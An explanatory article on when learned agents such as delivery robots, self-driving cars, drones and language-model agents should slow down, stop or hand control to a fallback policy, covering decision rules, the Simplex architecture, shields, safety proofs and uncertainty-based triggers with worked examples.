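# When learned agents should defer, slow down or hand control to a safer fallback policy

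## What it means for a learned agent to hand over control

A learned agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired from data, rather than by rules an engineer wrote. Examples include pavement delivery robots, driverless cars, and programs built on language models that write code or handle customers' requests. Training produces good behaviour in situations that resemble the training data, but much less reliably in others. Designers therefore usually add a second mechanism that can slow the agent, stop it, or give control to something they trust more, though engineers disagree about when that mechanism should act.

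A delivery robot handles a road crossing with a **learned policy**, a rule acquired through training that turns sensor readings into steering and speed. Zhou (2025), in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, describes the delivery company Coco Robotics' plan to pretrain such a policy on video from its fleet, refine it by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) in simulated streets, then train it further on the occasions when a human operator stepped in. A **monitor** watches the robot and its surroundings and decides whether the learned policy should stay in charge. The **trigger** is the condition that makes the monitor switch control to the **fallback policy**. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses other names for the same parts and traces the switching to the Simplex principle, a classical idea in control engineering that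 lets the high-performance controller keep its authority only while the monitored state allows it.

Road crossings are a hard case. The robot in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) avoided 17 of 19 obstacles on a 3.2-kilometre walk, but it needed a person's help to cross roads because its training had not covered crossings. Even a robot with the right training cannot rely on the traffic light alone. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018) gives the example of an ambulance speeding towards the junction while the pedestrian light is green, when the robot should wait. Suppose a robot is at the kerb with a green light and its learned policy outputs "go", but a fast vehicle has just appeared at the edge of the camera image. The monitor has a moment to leave the policy in charge or overrule it.

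Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the Baemin delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human help. At the fleet's present mileage, the rest still comes to more than 50 kilometres a month. One remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from a limit of two or three. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. This arrangement depends heavily on the trigger that calls the operator, because a person who is not watching cannot notice a problem that the monitor has missed.

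### What can take over

The mildest response is to slow down. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) describes delivery robots that move quickly in open areas and slow down near blind corners or in crowds. Stopping is more drastic. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion command to zero and locks its joint brakes. This leaves the task unfinished, and the researchers had to update the policy before the arm could complete tasks again.

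Agents can also undo, or roll back, some actions. A delivery robot with one wheel off the kerb can reverse, and a software agent can restore a file it has overwritten, though it cannot recall an email it has sent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) injects failed grasps, blocked paths and timeouts into simulated tasks and scores rollback separately from recovery, which is sensible because an agent can manage one without the other.

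The remaining responses pass control to something else. It may be a simpler controller, such as an emergency brake, a drone's safe hover or a restricted-speed mode. Simplicity helps because engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance, meaning the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Control may also pass to a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that monitors itself, estimating partway through an answer whether it will succeed and handing the question to a larger model if success looks unlikely.

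The fallback may also be a person. Streeter writes that when one of Serve's robots reaches a place it cannot safely cross, the system flags the condition and a remote supervisor gives guidance. The monitor that calls for the person can be a large model with written instructions. In *AURA* (2026), a model compares a delivery robot's predicted path with a human operator's reference path. It calls for a takeover if the robot's path overlaps a pedestrian, enters a restricted area or takes a wrong turn, but it tolerates small deviations. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of quitting when no helper could rescue the task.

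An agent that hands over control can also get it back. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent a novice and its helper an expert, and has a separate "coordination policy" choose which of them acts at each time step. Most earlier designs did not return control once the agent had yielded it, and escalation is also final in Shaikh's model. If control can return, an operator can steer the robot over the crossing and the learned policy can resume on the far pavement. The condition for returning control needs separate thought. If control returns whenever the risk estimate falls back below the threshold that triggered the handover, a robot whose estimate hovers around that threshold will switch repeatedly between the operator and the learned policy in the middle of the road.

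None of these fallbacks is safe by definition. One of Coco's robots crashed into a bus shelter in dull weather. A company vice president, quoted in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, blamed the crash partly on the light, which made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and partly on the human fallback, a remote operator who had mistakenly chosen to drive through the shelter.

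### The basic decision rule

A trigger therefore has to compare two risks. Let *p* be the chance of failure if the agent continues, *q* the chance of failure under the fallback, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of switching, such as an operator's time or a late delivery. Continuing costs *pL* on average. Switching costs *qL* + *c*. Switching is the cheaper course when *pL* > *qL* + *c*, and dividing by *L* gives the rule:

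*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

In an illustrative case, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. If *q* is 0.01 at the kerb, where the fallback is to wait on the pavement, the threshold is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and the robot should wait once its chance of failure passes 3 per cent. If *q* is 0.20 halfway across, where stopping leaves the robot in a traffic lane, the threshold rises to 0.22. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, going on has an expected loss of 10 in both places, while stopping has an expected loss of 3 at the kerb and 22 in mid-road. The robot should therefore wait at the kerb but keep going if it is already halfway across.

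An early version of this rule is C. K. Chow's from 1970, restated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). It lets a classifier decline to answer for a penalty *c*, where an error has a penalty of 1. If *c* is 0.2, the classifier answers only when one of two classes has a probability above 0.8. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models that can pass a decision to a person. They assume the person is always right, so *q* is zero, and the agent should escalate when its confidence falls below one minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. With the figures above, that threshold is 0.98.

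In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption of a perfect helper. They prove that, for a pair of classifiers, the best rule defers to the second only when its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for calling it. If the second model's error rate is the same for every input, a designer can ignore that model and set a threshold on the first one's confidence. This shortcut can fail when the second model is a specialist, because the first model will then hand over some low-confidence inputs on which the specialist does even worse. The robot at the crossing has the same problem, since waiting is an excellent fallback at the kerb but a poor one in the road.

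The rule simplifies by assigning the same loss to every failure, although hitting a pedestrian and being crushed by a car are not equally bad outcomes for a robot to cause or suffer. When the losses differ, one compares *p* times the first loss with *q* times the second, plus *c*. The rule also considers only switching now or never switching. Shaikh's fuller model lets the agent continue for one more step and then decide with more evidence, which can justify waiting where the simple rule would switch. But waiting in that model uses only computation, whereas a robot that rolls forward to get a better look may lose the chance to stop at the kerb.

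The monitor has no access to the true value of *p* either, so it uses a **failure score**, an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. A score is **calibrated** if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about three in a hundred situations scored at 0.03 end in failure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the robot's score is 0.02 too low and the designer has set the threshold at 0.03, the robot will continue until the risk reaches 0.05.

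### Three meanings of "fixed"

Much of the argument about triggers is over whether they should be fixed, but "fixed" can describe very different designs. It can mean a fixed limit on a physical quantity, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from pedestrians. Serve puts rule-based limits like these around its learned models. It can also mean a fixed threshold on a learned score. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches a walking humanoid robot to a balancing policy when a learned value, which rises as recovery becomes less likely, exceeds −0.2, or when the uncertainty of that value exceeds 0.2. Finally, it can mean a fixed response, like the arm that locks its brakes at an alarm. A designer can adopt any of these without the others. For example, a delivery robot might have a fixed minimum distance from cars but choose whether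 to brake or clear the road when a car comes closer than that.

A fixed threshold on a learned score also responds to context, because the score changes with the model's inputs, which may include camera images, the speed of traffic, the light and the robot's own recent motion. A threshold of 0.03 will stop the robot in rain with a van approaching and let it go on an empty street. But the design cannot respond to anything the score leaves out. If the score estimates only *p*, the threshold will be the same at the kerb and in mid-road, however much the fallbacks differ.

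The labels in the literature do not always follow this distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rightly criticises static rules for software agents such as "escalate after 20 iterations". Under that rule, a task that needs 50 iterations goes to a person too early, and one that should take five but is stuck goes too late. One of the "dynamic" replacements it recommends is to keep updating the probability of success and escalate when this falls below a minimum, say 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises content. But that minimum can still be constant for any given agent, in which case the improvement comes from a better score rather than a changing threshold.

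With a **fixed trigger**, designers choose the measured quantity and the threshold before deployment and keep both the same in every situation. With a **context-sensitive trigger**, the threshold or the decision depends on the situation, including what the fallback could achieve there.

### Alarms and unfamiliar conditions

A trigger can miss an alarm, leaving the learned policy in charge when the monitor should have switched, or raise a false one, taking control away when the policy would have managed. In *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017), a learned classifier made a dangerous miss when it judged a crossing safe although a car passed in front of the robot in the last second of the interval being assessed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls the corresponding errors in coding agents over-persistence and premature handoff. An over-persistent agent keeps issuing fruitless calls after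 it has enough evidence that a persistent fault is blocking its repair. An agent that hands off prematurely gives up before it has that evidence, or abandons a fault it could have repaired.

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) considers guards that score an agent's proposed actions for risk and send the risky ones to a human reviewer. It treats a miss as catastrophic and a false alarm as an annoyance. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and where failure is very harmful, the right threshold can look absurdly low. At the kerb, the rule is to switch at a risk of 3 per cent. About 97 of every hundred switches made at exactly that risk would turn out to be unnecessary, but switching would still have been the correct decision each time.

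Both kinds of error become harder to control under **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The pavement robot of 2021 sometimes strayed off the pavement in bright patches or where sunlight gave way to shadow. Streeter mentions snow and ice in Chicago and thunderstorms in Miami. The robot can change too. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a motion feasible for one robot arm may be infeasible for another. A handover can also cause a shift. In the setting that Danesh and colleagues study, the agent has mastered its training tasks without ever working alongside an expert, so the expert's interventions are also new to it. An operator may steer the robot somewhere its own policy would never have gone and then return control to it.

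A shift complicates the decision rule because it can raise *p* and make the estimate of *p* less accurate at the same time. Jitkrittum and colleagues list shift among the conditions in which confidence thresholds fail, because probabilities that were reasonable on the training data may be inaccurate on the new data. A monitor trained on the same streets as the policy may well fail in the same places.

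Engineers disagree about how much a trigger should take into account. Some want fixed limits that they can verify before deployment, because they think a crude but proven rule is worth more than a subtle one that nobody can check. Others would switch to the fallback when measured uncertainty is high, since no one can list in advance every situation that will confuse a learned policy. Others want thresholds and speeds to adjust to the surroundings, because the same uncertainty matters more beside a school than in an empty car park. Zhang and colleagues would use intervention value, the expected result of an override in a given state, including its drawbacks, and override only where that improves on continuing. Still others would train the agent to choose its own fallback. The disagreement is partly about priorities, but much of it is about facts: whether the usual tests show how a monitor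 behaves once its decisions take effect, whether triggers still work in unfamiliar conditions, whether stopping is safer than going on, and whether a person asked to take over can do so in time.

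## The case for fixed switching rules that can be verified

Control engineers were switching between trusted and untrusted controllers long before learned policies became common, a practice known as runtime assurance. Its central claim is that engineers may use a controller nobody can verify, provided that a rule they can verify will pass control to a trusted controller in time. Nobody can check what a neural network will do for every possible camera image, but a distance check and a brake are simple enough to analyse completely. As Al-Eryani (2026) explains in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, the appeal is that engineers never verify the learned policy, only the fallback and the switching condition, which are both small and deterministic.

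The approach also avoids estimating *p*, the chance that the learned policy will fail, which is the hardest part of applying the decision rule *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*. Engineers choose a fallback whose own chance of failure, *q*, is practically zero if it starts from the recoverable set, and they make sure it takes control while the system is still in that set. The monitor only has to determine whether the learned policy could take the system out of the set before the next check, however unlikely that may be. This calculation does not use the learned policy's confidence, so overconfidence caused by a strange image does not affect it. However, the rule also ignores *c*, the loss from switching, so it will often interrupt a learned policy that would have succeeded.

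### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Its fallback is a simple controller that typically halts the system.

In each control cycle, perhaps ten times a second, the learned policy proposes an action and the monitor works out where that action could lead by the next cycle. If every possible result lies in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the check. The monitor can simulate one step ahead, if the system is predictable enough, or it can compute all the states the system might reach in one step. Alternatively,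 the designer can shrink the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the system can move in one step, and the monitor then switches whenever the current state lies outside the smaller set. The last method needs almost no computation while the system runs, which makes it the easiest to verify.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use, because the rule depends on how the system moves and what its fallback can do.

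### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The design uses three nested sets of states. The largest is the safe set, which contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The recoverable set lies inside it, and the trigger set lies inside the recoverable set. The learned policy may act freely within the trigger set, and the monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the system leaves it. The gap between the trigger set and the edge of the recoverable set has to cover everything that can happen before the fallback takes effect.

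A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can let the learned policy continue until a crash is unavoidable. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a system of three states, which can be pictured as a start, a corridor and a crash. At the start, the fallback stays put, while the learned policy moves into the corridor. From the corridor, both controllers lead to the crash. The monitor allows the move because the corridor itself is safe, and the crash follows one step later. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because the corridor could be longer than the monitor's horizon.

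The remedy is to allow the learned policy's action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise to use the fallback. Suppose the system is in the recoverable set now. If the monitor allows the action, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the fallback acts, the next state is recoverable by the definition of the set. The same argument applies at every later step, so a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it.

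Phan and colleagues, for example, simulated an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The controller cannot take back a dose, so its most drastic safety measure is to switch off the pump. Their monitor simulates giving the proposed dose and then stopping the pump, and it blocks the dose if glucose would fall too far. Waiting until glucose fell to 4 would be too late, because insulin already delivered would push it lower still.

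This protection can also rule out safe behaviour, as Miller and colleagues show by changing one detail of their example. Suppose the learned policy would step back from the corridor to the start. It could then go back and forth for ever without harm. But the fallback would still crash from the corridor, so the corridor is not recoverable and the monitor never lets the learned policy enter it. A weak fallback therefore makes the whole system overly cautious. Conversely, a fast fallback needs a narrower margin and leaves the learned policy in control more often, which is why *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a fallback designed to reach safer states as fast as possible.

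Miller and colleagues tried to use the untrusted controller more by training the switch itself with reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. In simulations of cars and aircraft, the trained switch used the untrusted controller more than two standard lookahead methods did, often by more than 50 per cent. It also stayed safe from starting positions that were not in its training, while the lookahead methods sometimes led to violations. However, the lookahead methods were at a disadvantage because, in every scenario except cruise control, they checked the safe set instead of the recoverable set, which was too hard to compute. A trained switch also loses much of the appeal of a fixed rule, because it is another neural network and engineers can only test how it behaves from new starting points.

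### Braking on a dry road and a wet one

A car travels towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). Its fallback is to brake, which slows it by 5 m/s² on a dry road. Braking starts half a second after the trigger. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed, *t* is the delay and *a* is the deceleration. The car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, for a total of 50 metres. At this speed, the safe set is every distance above zero, the recoverable set is every distance above 40 metres, and the trigger set is every distance above 50 metres.

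On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 2.5 m/s². Braking then takes 80 metres and the whole stop takes 90. If the trigger is fixed at 50 metres, the car starts to brake 40 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. With a 90-metre trigger the car stops in time on the wet road, but on a dry road it will stop 40 metres short of obstacles that the learned policy might have handled easily.

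The designer can solve part of the problem by fixing the formula instead of the distance. The monitor then switches when the distance to the obstacle falls to the stopping distance at the current speed, which is 15 metres at 10 m/s on a dry road. The trigger is still fixed, because the monitor always compares the same quantity (the distance that would be left after a full stop) with the same threshold (zero).

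Grip is harder to handle because a car can measure its speed much more easily than the deceleration its brakes would achieve. The designer can assume the worst plausible road, which preserves the guarantee but makes the car overcautious most of the time. The monitor can instead estimate the grip and adjust to it, as in adaptive safety shields, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

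The delay deserves as much attention as the brakes. Al-Eryani points out that it includes the time the monitor takes to estimate the system's state from its measurements. Making a monitor less prone to false alarms uses up the same margin. If the car's monitor waits another half-second for a second reading to confirm the first, it must trigger 10 metres earlier.

### Proofs and practice in aviation

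Aviation has taken up the method with particular interest. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote the Simplex switch as a mathematical program and proved its safety in a system that checks every logical step by computer. Their monitor does not watch continuously but takes samples, with a known maximum time between them. To apply the general proof to a particular drone, an engineer must establish three facts:

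1. The drone starts in a safe state from which either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback would work.
2. The learned policy cannot break the safety limit between two samples, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the drone is in a state from which the fallback works.
3. From any such state, the fallback keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

The proof treats the learned policy as a black box and assumes only limits on its speed. In one example, a drone follows another and must not come too close, and its fallback is to brake to a minimum speed. The proof showed that the time between sensor samples must be no longer than the drone takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. In another example, the fallback moves the drone sideways around an oncoming aircraft while it continues towards its destination, so switching to a verified fallback does not have to mean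 abandoning the task.

Slagel and colleagues note that NASA and the standards body ASTM have both published guidance on runtime assurance. ASTM's standard, F3269, covers aircraft systems with functions too complex for conventional verification. The same design can guard against human error. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, in effect treats the pilot as the unverified controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. The system does not have to determine whether a pilot failed to pull up because of unconsciousness, disorientation or distraction, and this is much of the method's appeal for learned policies too.

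### Giving control back

In the original Simplex designs, the fallback stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. That is safe, but it often keeps the machine from doing its job. More recent designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), let the monitor return control once the system is safe and stable again. To prevent rapid switching, designers usually make the condition for returning control stricter than the one for taking it away.

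Phan and colleagues' study uses a fixed switching rule for a small simulated rover, which has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle. At top speed it needs another 20 centimetres to brake, and the designers add 1 centimetre for obstacles that might protrude between sensors. The fallback therefore takes over if the learned policy's next action would leave the rover at top speed with less than 41 centimetres of clearance. It returns control only when clearance reaches 81 centimetres. The rover can cover the extra 40 centimetres in five control steps, so the fallback cannot be triggered again immediately.

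Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues use the same idea for groups of robots. Each robot computes a number that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The fallback takes over when the number is less than its largest possible drop in one step, and returns control when the number exceeds several times that drop. The robots in each pair split the responsibility for avoiding each other equally, so neither needs information about the other's plans.

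Phan and colleagues also used the time under the fallback to retrain the learned policy. While the fallback drove, the policy kept proposing actions without carrying them out, and the training penalised any proposal that would have left the recoverable set. They ran the rover from 10,000 starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. They also tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the gain could well be smaller in a new environment. In the artificial pancreas, where the researchers had deliberately undertrained the policy, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

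### Checking a plan instead of a controller

A verified fallback can be difficult to build. No standard method exists for systems with complicated dynamics, and many controllers that work well in practice are hard to verify formally. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduces an architecture in which neither controller needs verification, because the monitor checks each plan just before using it.

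At every step the learned policy proposes one command. The fallback builds a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as stopped at the side of the road. The monitor tests the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the plan it stored one step earlier.

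Suppose the car from the dry road is 55 metres from the obstacle, and the learned policy proposes to keep going at 20 m/s for another half-second. Doing that and then braking would take 50 metres, so the monitor accepts the plan. Half a second later, the car is 45 metres away and the learned policy proposes the same thing. This would again take 50 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The car follows the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops after 40 metres, 5 metres short of the obstacle.

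The safety proof requires only a safe plan at the start and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejects every plan would also satisfy it, so Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The learned policy keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the planner and monitor miss no safe plan. In one of their examples, 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks cross a circle. Two aircraft collide when the networks fly without the plan check, but with it all 15 cross at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout.

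Miller and colleagues count this method as safe only if every safe state is also recoverable. The theorem requires less, but each stored plan must be safe indefinitely. This is easy to show for a parked car. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its plan might end with every aircraft circling in separate airspace until a person intervenes. The method also needs an accurate model and enough computing power to finish the checks, or it will keep falling back on stored plans.

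### Shields

Shielding applies the same principle to individual actions. Before deployment, a program works out which actions in each state leave the agent with a course of action that guarantees safety. The resulting shield blocks or replaces all other actions. Miller and colleagues describe this step as a game against the environment, which requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation. Phan and colleagues add that the original method works only for systems with a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must first simplify any system that moves continuously.

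A shield can also leave the learned policy dependent on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum while a shield replaced every unrecoverable action with a recoverable one. Training used only the replacement, so the controllers had no examples from which to learn what to avoid. When the researchers removed the shield, these controllers took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps. Controllers trained with a penalty for the same mistakes made none and balanced the pendulum for the full 500 steps.

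### Using the learned policy's own estimate

The designs so far ignore the learned policy's estimate of how well it is doing. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses this estimate without relying on its accuracy. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a critic alongside the policy to estimate the total future reward from each state. The paper's method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the critic to decide when the learned policy may act. Its guarantee covers reaching a goal and staying there, which the fallback is known to do, though perhaps slowly.

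The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. Whenever the current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the wrapper uses the fallback, except that it sometimes picks the learned policy at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the system reaches the goal, the fallback takes over by default.

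The guarantee holds even if the critic is badly wrong. The designers cap the critic's output, and each non-random turn the learned policy takes must raise the reference by at least the fixed amount, so the number of these turns is finite. If the reference starts at −500, the cap is 0 and the required improvement is 0.05, there can be at most 10,000 of them. The random turns also run out eventually, with probability one. Once both kinds have run out, only the fallback acts, so the system reaches the goal with at least the probability that the fallback alone would guarantee.

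Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, using learned policies from early, middle and late in training. They also compared it with policies trained under an explicit penalty for missing the goal. The table shows the average total reward for three of the tasks, where less negative is better, followed by the share of 100 runs that ended at the goal. The wrapper results use the "Guarded" setting, which the researchers recommend as the default.

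| Task and quality of learned policy | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | CALF-Wrapper | Policy trained with goal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak | −373 (100%) | −1,096 (0%) | −376 (100%) | −1,148 (0%) |
| Pendulum, strong | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart, weak | −763 (100%) | −1,156 (8%) | −614 (100%) | −1,119 (97%) |
| Pole on a cart, strong | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
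| Underwater vehicle, weak | −660 (100%) | −5,824 (5%) | −1,889 (100%) | −6,460 (1%) |
| Underwater vehicle, strong | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

With a strong learned policy, the wrapper got a higher average reward than either the learned policy or the fallback alone, even though the fallback supplied about 84 per cent of the actions on these tasks. With a weak learned policy, the underwater vehicle reached its goal every time, but its reward was far worse than the fallback's alone, since a guarantee of reaching the goal doesn't limit what happens on the way.

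The guarantee also doesn't specify when the system will reach the goal. In the fourth task, a robot can collect a treasure before going to its goal. With a strong learned policy and the Guarded setting, it always reached the goal in time and scored 33, against −30 for the fallback alone. A looser setting that gave the learned policy more random turns scored 34, but only 6 per cent of runs ended at the goal. The guarantee still applied in principle, but the runs ended before the fallback had enough time to get there. All of these results come from simulation. Malaniya and colleagues state that the method does not prevent collisions or enforce any other safety limit, so it complements a Simplex monitor but cannot replace one.

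### SafetyNet on the road

Fixed checks can still screen a learned driver's decisions when a full proof is not feasible, as an early test on public roads showed. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a driving policy on 300 hours of human driving and checked each path it proposed against fixed rules. The rules rejected paths that the car could not physically follow, that broke traffic law, or that came too close to the predicted positions of other road users. The system replaced each rejected path with the closest acceptable one from a set that included keeping speed, keeping distance and emergency stopping.

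In simulation, the rules cut collisions by 95 per cent, from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles, and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent. The car also became more passive, and episodes in which it fell well behind the human driver's recorded progress rose by 29.5 per cent, from 214 to 277 per thousand miles. Collisions stayed close to zero even with policies trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which supports the claim that a good monitor makes safety depend less on the quality of the learned policy.

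The researchers then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9 per cent of the time. This showed that the system could work in real traffic, but the distance was too short to confirm the reduction in collisions. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per thousand miles, one would expect fewer than one in 150 miles.

### Hazards that the rule does not measure

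The main objection to fixed rules is that they cover only the hazards that appear in the quantities they monitor. SafetyNet's rules, for example, set no limit on how close the car could come to the lane boundary and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one of its failures in simulation, the car was already near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The car's earlier path had passed every check, and by the time a check failed, the fallback could no longer leave a comfortable gap.

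Measurements can also be wrong. One of Coco's robots hit a glass bus shelter, and if its sensors did not register the glass, a distance rule would have failed as easily as a learned policy. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for mobile networks, where a monitor may rely on reports from phones that an attacker controls. If the attacker controls enough of the measurements, a safe course and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, and no monitor that relies on those readings can tell them apart, however good its model. The safety proofs for switching rules also assume that the fallback is as safe as its designers believe, which is doubtful if it means stopping in a traffic lane.

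A fixed rule needs to measure a hazard's effect but does not need to recognise its cause. A learned policy might drive towards a wall because of glare, a software fault or a sticker on a sign, and nobody can list all such causes in advance. A monitor that measures the distance to the wall will brake whatever the cause. A fixed rule's assumptions, such as the rover's 1-centimetre allowance between sensors, are also written down, so engineers can test each one and correct any that prove false. Engineers can rarely do this with a learned failure score, because its assumptions lie in its training data.

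This reply is convincing for collisions, overspeed and insulin overdoses, where a few measurements describe the danger and physics limits how fast it can develop. Designers can extend the rules to check more quantities, although SafetyNet suggests that each new check may make the system more passive. The reply is weaker for software agents. A fixed rule can stop a coding agent from deleting files outside its own folder or spending more than a set amount. But if an agent is about to email a customer the wrong contract terms, the danger lies in the meaning of the text, and there is no quantity like stopping distance for a rule to check.

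## The case for triggers based on measured uncertainty

An agent that is about to email a customer the wrong contract terms may show signs of trouble in its calculations, such as almost equal probabilities for two incompatible versions of the terms. Many researchers would therefore hand control to a fallback policy when the learned policy's choice of action is uncertain or its inputs look unlike its training data. A monitor that checks for these conditions doesn't have to identify the cause of the problem, and it can respond to hazards that nobody thought to write a rule for.

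Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give two reasons against training a classifier to recognise failures. Making a robot fail on purpose can endanger it and its surroundings, and a robot in the real world can fail in more ways than anyone could label. Successful runs are easier to collect, so their monitor, FIPER, learns only from those and treats lasting departures from them as a warning.

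### Scores for doubt and unfamiliarity

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, the simplest uncertainty scores come from the probabilities it gives them. Suppose the delivery robot's policy gives "go" a probability of 0.50, "wait" 0.45 and "turn back" 0.05. The highest action probability is 0.50, and a low value is a sign of doubt. The margin is the gap between the top two actions, here 0.05. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 0.86 in this example. It is zero when one action has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

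These scores can conflict. If "go" stays at 0.50 but five alternatives have 0.10 each, the highest probability is unchanged. The margin rises to 0.40, suggesting less doubt, but the entropy rises to 1.50, suggesting more. At a kerb, a near-tie between going and waiting is probably more worrying than several unlikely alternatives, so the margin would be the better guide.

A robot arm produces continuous movements, so the monitor has to sample several and compare them. Their variance can be high even when every sampled movement is fine, for example when the arm could pass an obstacle on either side. FIPER sorts the samples into bins and computes the entropy, which stays low if they form a few tight groups. Another option is to train several models on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. The models tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to differ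 elsewhere, but running them all takes more computation.

Other scores measure distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance compares the network's internal features with their average in training, and gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little. If a feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 13 is three standard deviations away, but with a standard deviation of 3 it is only one. FIPER instead uses random network distillation. It trains one network, only on observations from successful runs, to copy the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The copying error is larger on unfamiliar observations, so it serves as a novelty score.

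A policy may still work well when an input is unfamiliar, such as a table with a new tablecloth, so FIPER raises an alarm only when novelty and action entropy are both high over a short period. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor will miss failures that raise only one of the two scores.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A raw score has no natural cut-off. Conformal calibration supplies one with a known false-alarm rate:

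1. Run the agent many times and keep the successful runs.
2. For each of these, record the highest score it reached at any moment.
3. Sort these maxima from smallest to largest. For *n* runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If another successful run resembles these, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent.

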